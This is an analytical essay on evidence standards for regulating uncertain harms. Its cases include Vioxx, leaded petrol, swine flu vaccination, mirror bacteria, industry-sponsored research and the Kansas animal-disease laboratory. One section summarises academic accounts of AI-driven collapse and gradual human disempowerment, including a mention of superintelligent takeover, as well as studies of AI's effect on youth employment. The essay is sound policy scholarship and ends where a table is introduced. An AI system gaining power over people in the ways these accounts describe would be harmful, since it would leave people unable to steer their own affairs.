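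Reporting schemes work badly when a drug causes a common illness. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and a doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts, and the trial couldn't test that explanation because it had no placebo group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, when a trial with a placebo group showed roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. American regulators now also search insurance records, which include patients whose doctors didn't suspect a drug.

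### Slow harms attributed to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once in November 2022, so researchers had no planned comparison group. Exposure to AI is also harder to define than exposure to lead. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental health regulation, suggests that some AI harms may build up like low doses of a chemical. One of its examples is a hiring program that consistently ranks certain candidates slightly lower, a pattern that no single rejection would reveal. Unlike chemicals, though, AI models keep changing as companies update them, and a small change can make a model more or less safe. A useful exposure record would therefore include the model version as well as the hours of use, and an archive of old versions would let researchers test them later.

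Companies hold most of these records and have so far set many of the triggers. A trigger is weak if the company can withdraw it, even for good reasons. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) describes one that OpenAI withdrew. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion among four risks it would track, with a scale from low to critical. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying that such risks did not fit a framework meant for specified severe harms, and left them to its usage policies, which had no published thresholds. A narrower category, harmful manipulation, appeared in a new OpenAI document in May 2026, after California and the European Union had imposed legal duties.

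Some philosophers and AI researchers think that slow harms could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative path. On that path, smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust, and each makes the others worse. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fabricated media have ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

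Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of control that needs neither a collapse nor a hostile AI:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, consumers and taxpayers.
2. Organisations that replace people with cheaper and more capable AI outcompete those that don't.
3. People lose leverage as they become less necessary. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
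4. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies spend their new wealth on lobbying.
5. People end up unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance, conflict and correction. He is partly right, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't stop the process. They answer that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, those people come to depend on the state. This shows how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Workers' share of American income has also stayed near 60% through more than a century of automation, which is evidence against their account. They reply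 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may replace human thinking of every kind.

Measurements could help test both arguments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest most of the table's measurements for disempowerment, and those for collapse follow from Kasirzadeh's account.

| | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | How fast power, payments and other services recover from failures, and how many services one fault disables | Shares of income going to workers and to AI, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes |
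| Evidence for it | Shocks of the same size do more damage as AI use spreads | Workers' share falls while the economy grows, and voters lose influence over policy |
| Evidence against it | Recovery stays as fast or gets faster | Wages and voters' influence hold up despite wide AI use |
| Main difficulty | A weakened system can look normal until the shock comes | Growth can hide the loss, and workers' share can fall for other reasons |

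Neither paper gives a threshold for how far any of these figures would have to move before the danger became serious. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves it for later work. Without thresholds, nobody can set a trigger for action, and supporters can read almost any trend as an early stage of the process.

### Who is taking the entry-level jobs?

Young people's employment best illustrates how hard it is to attribute a slow harm to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment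 in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving, and there was no similar gap among older workers.

The 19% describes a gap between two groups of jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't measure the effect of AI. Several of their own checks give reason for care:

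- Taking account of how many graduates work in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18% to 9%. This may remove a false effect, or part of the real one, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
- Exposed occupations had boomed early in the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. The gap has since gone about 17 points beyond that.
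- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13% in the payroll data but 2% in a large national survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services.

The main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predicted similar falls of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank towards zero. The two are hard to separate because they affect largely the same occupations, with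 a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with their payroll data, but AI exposure still predicted a decline.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates, from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% after it. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais point out that the rise began before AI use was widespread. This is good evidence against AI as the original cause, but weaker evidence about the gap that kept widening until June 2026, because their estimate compares 2017–2019 with 2022–2024, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025.

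Two other arguments against AI as the cause differ in strength. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that employ few graduates, so this hardly rules AI out. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds only weak evidence of a link between AI adoption and job losses within occupations. Its one statistically significant estimate for 2022–2025 is about the same size as one for 2016–2019, before these tools existed, although the earlier estimate could be due to chance.

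More figures on exposed occupations won't settle the dispute. Researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different things:

| Comparison | If remote work is the main cause | If AI is the main cause | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller | Young workers keep pace | Young workers fall behind | They fall behind (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
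| Firms that bring staff back to the office | Firms hire beginners again | Hiring of beginners stays low | One large firm hired beginners again, except for scattered teams (Emanuel and colleagues) |
| Jobs where AI replaces tasks, and jobs where it assists people | Little difference | Larger falls where it replaces tasks | Larger falls where it replaces tasks (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
| Similar firms that adopt AI at different times, with the same office rules | No difference | Early adopters cut hiring first | No clear answer yet |

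The last comparison would be the most informative. It needs records of each worker's age, job and days in the office, and of when their team began using AI and what for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison because the firms in their payroll data are anonymous. *Graduating Into Disruption* (2026), co-written by Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren, instead measures exposure to AI by college subject, using the jobs that graduates took before the technology spread, so AI can't have influenced the measure. But subjects that lead to exposed jobs probably lead to remote ones too, so the study would still need a separate measure of remote work.

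The two causes may also work together. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into digital tasks that AI could then take over. If so, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame, because removing either one might restore much of the hiring.

On present evidence, remote work probably caused much of the early damage, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the widening since. A government could prepare for both before knowing how much each contributed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks these figures continuously, and officials could decide today how large the gap must be, and how long it must last, to trigger a training subsidy for beginners.

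### When monitoring comes too late

Monitoring helps only if the harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it in time. The delay between exposure and response includes the latency of the harm and the time needed to detect it and act. Suppose a factory product exposes 50,000 new people a year to a dangerous dust, the disease takes 30 years to appear, and the government needs five more years to respond. By then 1.75 million people have breathed the dust, and a ban can't undo their exposure. Stopping lead exposure helps more, because blood lead begins to fall within weeks, although that doesn't undo the harm to a child's development.

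Regulators who wait until a technology has spread before regulating it are relying on what *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls a forgiving nature, one without sudden collapses or permanent losses. The entry-level job market is only partly forgiving. A subsidy in 2028 could help that year's graduates, but 2024 graduates would already have missed years of training, and people who start work in a weak market tend to earn less afterwards.

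The two catastrophic arguments about AI leave much less room for a late response. In Kasirzadeh's account, the indicators may look tolerable until a threshold is crossed, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people gradually lose the power to act on them. Triggers for either would have to prompt action well before the danger, while the evidence was still weak and acting would look premature. For a sudden catastrophe, only near misses can be monitored, so most of the evidence has to come before release.

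## Setting the standard of proof

Anyone who acts before a harm is certain has to decide how much evidence is enough. People often merge that decision with the separate questions of who must produce the evidence and what happens in the meantime.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court can't punish anyone until it does. The maker of a new medicine must run trials showing that the benefits outweigh the risks before selling it. Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol made critics prove an actual hazard while sales continued. Other combinations are possible. A regulator could make a manufacturer pay for tests but let it keep selling until a fixed date, when the results are due.

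A standard of proof matters little if nobody has to produce evidence. *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (Shrader-Frechette, 2024) reports that a 1976 American law left 62,000 untested chemicals on the market because they were already in use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it. The makers of leaded petrol lacked that reason. Putting the burden of proof on the company doesn't mean demanding certainty, so someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be.

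### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Suppose a restriction costs C whether or not a danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Allowing the activity then costs pL on average, and restricting it costs C. Restriction is cheaper when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If the loss L is 100 times the cost of restriction C, the regulator should restrict whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. At 2%, about 98 of every 100 restrictions would be unnecessary. The 100 restrictions would cost 100C but prevent about two losses of 100C each. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) applies similar reasoning to Socrates' defence of inquiry. If knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of seeking it, inquiry makes sense even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

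The rule assumes that the restriction prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. C has to include the benefits people give up and any harm from whatever they use instead. L may deserve extra weight if the loss is catastrophic, for the reasons Kaplan and Garrick gave against multiplying probability by consequence.

A significance test at the 95% level checks whether chance alone would produce a result at least this strong no more than 5% of the time if there were no danger. It doesn't account for how plausible the danger was beforehand, how likely the study was to detect it, or how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the table below, the danger has a 5% probability before the study, and the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no danger.

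| Result of the study | Probability that the danger is real | If L is 100 times C | If L is twice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, in a study that detects half of real effects | 34% | Restrict | Allow |
| Not significant, in the same study | 2.7% | Restrict | Allow |
| Not significant, in a study that detects 95% of real effects | 0.3% | Allow | Allow |

A regulator who waits for a statistically significant result would make the wrong decision in two of these six cases. The regulator would restrict the activity after a significant result when the loss is only twice the cost, and allow it after a weak study finds nothing when the loss is a hundred times the cost.

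### When waiting is worth the cost

The C/L rule compares acting now with never acting, but a regulator can often delay. Suppose a product would bring benefits of 20 and has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. That chance is below C/L, which is 20%, so a permanent ban is not justified, and releasing the product is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average. Suppose also that a one-year delay would reduce the benefits to 18, and that a study in that year would settle whether the product causes the loss. If the regulator waits, there is a 90% chance that the product is safe and brings benefits of 18, and a 10% chance that the regulator bans it and it brings nothing, for an average of 16.2. Waiting is therefore better than releasing the product now, provided the study costs less than 6.2.

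Without the study, a year's delay would just reduce the average from 10 to 8. Waiting can also be a mistake if the harm is reversible. If the company could withdraw a dangerous product after a net loss of only 5, immediate release with careful monitoring would be worth 17.5 on average.

Whether a harm is reversible depends on what people value. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, discusses a dam that would kill a river's native trout. Engineers could later remove the dam and restock the river with another kind of trout, which would reverse the harm for people who value the fishing but not for those who value the native trout.

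In 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. American officials had to choose between acting and waiting. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, with a budget of $135 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would prevent the whole loss, the programme was worthwhile in purely financial terms if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5%.

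A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Some officials objected that distribution would then take too long, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. The objection was serious, but the committee never properly discussed it or the proposal. Later tests on volunteers and monkeys suggested that the virus was mild.

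About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The pandemic never came. Deciding to vaccinate may still have been better than doing nothing, given what officials knew in March. But they could have stored the vaccine for possible later use instead of giving injections that couldn't be undone.

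### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Scientists face the same problem when they decide what to report. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the atomic bomb scientists had required. Compton's interview, published six years later, suggests that he would have accepted a risk of up to three in a million.

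Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also take this risk when they choose methods, record data and interpret results. For example, a pathologist who is unsure whether a spot in a rat's liver is a tumour still has to classify it, and either classification could be wrong.

Choosing a significance level also means trading false alarms against missed effects. A study that looks only for an increase in disease might miss half of real effects with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the researchers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, they would miss about 75%, and if they raised it to 20%, they would miss about 21%. Reducing both errors requires a better study. With four times as many subjects, they would miss only 5% of real effects at the original false-alarm rate.

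Jeffrey objects that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be strong enough to give it to monkeys but not to children, so no single level of evidence suits every use. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and replied that anyone who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%. But a scientist can be 3% confident without accepting that further hypothesis, or can give a range.

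Douglas's better reply is that decision-makers never see many of the choices behind the probability, so they can't make those choices themselves. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that practical constraints force advisers to make value judgements. For example, an adviser who may say only "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide which way to round. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey.

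Jeffrey seems right about the final report, because one honest probability can serve many people who face different costs. Douglas seems right that the number depends on earlier judgements. Readers can therefore ask for the probability and for how much it would change if the scientists made those judgements differently. Asking for both also makes it harder to count caution twice. Suppose scientists think a danger has a 0.5% probability but report 2% to be safe. A regulator who has already set a low threshold of 1% because the loss would be large will then impose a restriction that the C/L rule doesn't support.

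### The precautionary principle

Governments often discuss these choices in terms of the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry" in its basic form. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. This is consistent with the C/L rule, because a probability far short of certainty can still exceed C/L. Persson mentions critics who find the Rio version too weak because it rules out an excuse for inaction without specifying what to do.

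A group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under it, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a stricter rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level.

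Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both acting and not acting. In 1976, vaccinating 200 million people against swine flu risked unknown side effects, while not vaccinating them risked a pandemic. If both outcomes were below the fixed level, Peterson's rule would rule out both options. The objection succeeds against any version that considers the dangers of a technology but not those of restricting it.

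Some defenders have narrowed the precautionary principle in response. Daniel Steel requires that a version of the principle not forbid the same precaution it recommends. Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under four conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, people must care little about gains beyond the minimum this choice guarantees, the other options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic.

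Precise rules can still give different answers about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail. Losing the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to land animals counts as a loss of 5. The worst case is a loss of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so a rule that considers only worst cases favours doing nothing. A rule that minimises the greatest possible regret favours adding the chemical, because the avoidable loss is 7 if it is left out when it would have saved the lake, but only 5 if it is added needlessly. Under the C/L rule, the choice depends on the evidence, and adding the chemical makes sense if the chance that it would save the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%.

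### Large stakes and tiny probabilities

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing one could be fatal. Price therefore wants more evidence from people who dismiss a warning of catastrophe than from people who raise it. He is writing about AI, where people still disagree about who has the burden of proof.

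Price's argument is strongest as a case for investigating, because a warning can deserve investigation at a much lower probability than would justify a restriction. If L is 100 times C, a ban is justified only when the probability of harm is above 1%. But a study that costs a thousandth of C and would settle the question is worth doing at a probability of only about one in 100,000.

The argument is harder to use when someone claims a tiny probability of an enormous loss. If the claimed loss is ten billion times C, the rule requires restriction at a probability of one in ten billion, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new technology. Price accepts this worry, known as Pascal's mugging, and would rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

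As the example of the dropped pencil showed, there must also be some reason to think that the activity makes disaster more likely. If decision-makers ignore risks below a cutoff, such as one in a million, they should apply it to the total risk from all activities, because small risks add up. A thousand independent activities, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, would together have about a 0.1% chance of causing one.

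### How common are false alarms?

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested critics' claim that precaution leads to many needless rules. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from experts, and accepted four as genuine.

Their definition has two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose it. The chapter by Hansen and Tickner lists the verdicts, which add up as follows:

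| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

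In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomes the attempt by Hansen and colleagues but argues that their criteria count some highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they treated deliberately high official estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox says that even a nonexistent danger could count as real by those criteria.

The large uncertain group makes the result even less secure. Without the other three groups, 64 cases remain, of which 28 are real, 32 uncertain and 4 false alarms. The share of false alarms would be 6% if every uncertain danger is real and 56% if none is. The definition also leaves out harm from scares that led to no regulation. Fewer British parents vaccinated their children after the MMR scare, but the scare doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

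Critics picked the 88 cases as examples of overreaction, so the cases are also not a representative sample of precautionary decisions and can't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. They do show that lists of supposed false alarms need checking, since these lists included ozone depletion and global warming. When the possible loss is 100 times the cost of a restriction, the C/L rule allows many false alarms, so a regulator that raises very few may be acting too late.

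### The cost of a needless restriction

Food irradiation fits poorly with Hansen and Tickner's argument that false alarms mostly cost money and that regulators can correct them quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. Better hygiene might have prevented some of that illness, but nobody who got food poisoning could tell whether irradiation would have prevented it.

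A needless restriction can therefore cause slow, diffuse harm too. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, about 27 people die for each day of unnecessary delay, and their families will probably never know that the medicine could have saved them. Deaths from a bad medicine are easier to trace to the regulator who approved it, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Companies that profit from a product have the opposite motive. An analysis should estimate deaths from delay and deaths from bad medicines with the same methods and the same care about uncertainty.

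Regulators can sometimes reduce a suspected harm without creating another. In the 1970s they learned that nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture lowered the amount of nitrite in bacon and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat fell by about four-fifths over 20 years, and protection against botulism did not weaken.

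### Recombinant DNA and mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have several times called for limits on their own work before anyone had shown that it caused harm. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours might escape. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

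The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them substantially in 1979. Researchers had meanwhile tested some of the fears behind them. In a high-security laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The rules did make some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a secure laboratory at Porton Down in England because of the containment requirements. But the regulators could loosen the rules as evidence came in, so most of the burden on researchers was temporary.

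Mirror-image bacteria are a harder case. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without limit. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. They concluded that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

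| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | More for experiments that seemed more dangerous | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger |
| Who must produce it | Researchers, with public funding | In effect, anyone who wants to build one |
| What happens meanwhile | Most work continues under safeguards | Nobody builds one, but work on mirror molecules continues |
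| Safe tests | Possible for many of the main fears | Possible only for parts of the argument |
| Cost of the limits | Delays to research and medicines | Small for whole bacteria, larger if the limits cover earlier steps |

The C/L rule supports the limit on whole mirror bacteria even if the danger is fairly unlikely. The possible loss is enormous, and the cost of the limit is small because chemists can make many useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell. Building a mirror bacterium was also thought to be at least a decade away, so a pause would interrupt little current work.

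Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium that year. By then much of the dispute was about where restrictions on research should begin. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Banning the ribosome would sacrifice more benefits than banning the finished bacterium, and would prevent less harm if other obstacles still kept scientists from turning the ribosome into a living cell.

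Releasing a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads could cause the disaster the test was meant to rule out, and even a sealed laboratory could leak. If that test were the only evidence accepted, the limit could never be lifted, even if the original argument for it proved weak. Scientists can avoid this by agreeing in advance which indirect results would change their minds. Without building a mirror organism, they can, for example, expose immune cells to mirror proteins or check whether ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Strong immune responses or poor growth would weaken the case for the limit, and the opposite results would strengthen it.

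## Getting the evidence checked by people without a stake

A company that bears the burden of proof usually chooses the tests, pays for them and decides which results to publish. Each of these can bias the findings, even if nobody falsifies data.

### Tilting a study without faking it

A company can make its new painkiller look better by testing it against a rival drug at too low a dose. In 1994 Paula Rochon and colleagues examined 56 manufacturer-supported trials of arthritis drugs. The manufacturer's drug did at least as well as the other drug in all 56. When the doses weren't equivalent, the manufacturer's drug was usually given at the higher dose.

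A study's results also depend on which outcomes it counts and for how long. The published report of the 2000 Vioxx trial counted stomach problems for a month longer than heart attacks, so it left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

Someone who hopes to find no harm can also run small or short studies, or demand more certainty than the decision needs. Shrader-Frechette (2017), in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, gives an example of the last of these. In 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed diesel exhaust as a known cause of cancer, after a study of 12,315 American miners found more lung cancer among those with more exposure. In 2017 the EPA still relied on a 2002 assessment that gave no number for the cancer risk, partly because records of past exposure were poor and the mechanism was unknown. The miners' study had since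 improved on those records. Excessive demands for certainty can therefore come from agencies with no product to protect.

Shrader-Frechette blames industry lawsuits alone for delaying the miners' results from 1995 to 2012. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers counted deaths up to the end of 1997.

Selective publication can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a danger is real and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it. A company that runs four studies has a 94% chance of getting at least one that finds nothing, and it can publish that one and withhold the rest.

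In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

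### How much sponsorship matters

A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference either way.

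Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies try to sponsor trials of drugs they expect to work. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which drug, so a reader who checks only those points will miss much of the problem.

The gap can be far wider when a whole industry is under threat. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it isn't, compared with 13% of the others. The industry may have hired people who already agreed with it, but that doesn't change how much a reader should learn from them.

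Suppose a reader thinks a product is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and that any reviewer would clear a harmless product. If reviewers also clear 94% of harmful products, their approval should raise the reader's confidence that this one is harmless only from 50% to 52%. If they clear 13% of harmful products, their approval should raise that confidence to 88%.

### The tobacco documents

Outsiders rarely learn why a company chose one study over another. The tobacco industry is the best-documented exception, because lawsuits and a leak made millions of its internal documents public.

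In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The council they set up spent about $300 million over four decades. Much of the money went to competent work on how cancer develops in general, which was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused it. Company lawyers chose some projects for their value in court. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" in 1969.

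The companies also kept results to themselves. In the 1980s, a German laboratory owned by Philip Morris tested the smoke that drifts from the burning end of a cigarette. Using the company's records, Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz reported in 2005 that this smoke was about four times as toxic per gram as the smoke that smokers inhale. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

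The documents show that a reader of the published studies could not have found the problem. Because they come from an industry that ended up in court, they can't show how common such behaviour is. Kehoe's control of research on leaded petrol also made problems hard to detect, since hardly anyone outside his laboratory had data to compare with his.

### When only the developer can do the work

Developers reply that nobody else has the data or the skill, and they are often right. Johnson cites CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists come there for research, and an anthropologist's finding that particle physicists form a close community whose members nearly all know each other or want to. Even Giddings, the author from outside CERN, was expecting a visiting post there while he worked on the dense-star argument about black holes.

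Relying on insiders has drawbacks even when their physics is good. John Ellis, one of CERN's reviewers, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson also shows that the wording grew stronger as the result moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the CERN review that relied on their work found "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the review as "proof".

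Outsiders don't need to do all of the work, though. The companies ran the antidepressant trials, but Turner could expose the unpublished ones because the FDA held a record of every trial. The developer can supply and explain the data while somebody else picks the questions and checks the answers. People in neighbouring fields can help too. For example, an astrophysicist can check the evidence on white dwarfs without having worked on a collider.

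### From 70% to 0.1% in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace an old animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, near New York, with a new one in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. Researchers there would work on foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads so easily that one outbreak can halt a country's meat exports. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

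The department's 2010 assessment estimated how often different accidents would happen. The Council's committee calculated that these estimates implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside during the laboratory's 50-year life, or about 2.4% a year. Such an outbreak would cost $9 billion to $50 billion. The committee also found the assessment incomplete. For example, it left out the daily cleaning of rooms that held large animals and didn't properly consider the nearby university veterinary clinics.

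In 2012, with the design further along, the department put the 50-year chance at about 0.1%, cutting its estimate of the yearly risk by a factor of about a thousand. A second committee found that the revised assessment relied on unsupported, optimistic rates of human error, underestimated the amount of virus available to escape, and mishandled failures that could happen together. It concluded that the assessment was not an adequate basis for judging the risk.

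The first review showed that the department's own numbers implied a large risk, but not that 70% was right, because the committee had found faults in those numbers. The second review showed that the department had not justified 0.1%. Some of the fall from 70% to 0.1% may have been real, since engineers had improved the design, but neither committee produced its own estimate.

A reader can still adjust the revised figure for the chance that it is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the improvements made no difference and the old figure was right, the 50-year risk is about 7%, some 65 times the revised figure. In 2007 the same virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through a leaking drain, and infected nearby farms.

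The government built the Kansas laboratory and held an opening ceremony in 2023. Congress had required a review, but not a favourable one.

### Who can look, publish and stop

Reviewers can be independent in one respect and helpless in another. The table compares the usual arrangements, though details vary between countries.

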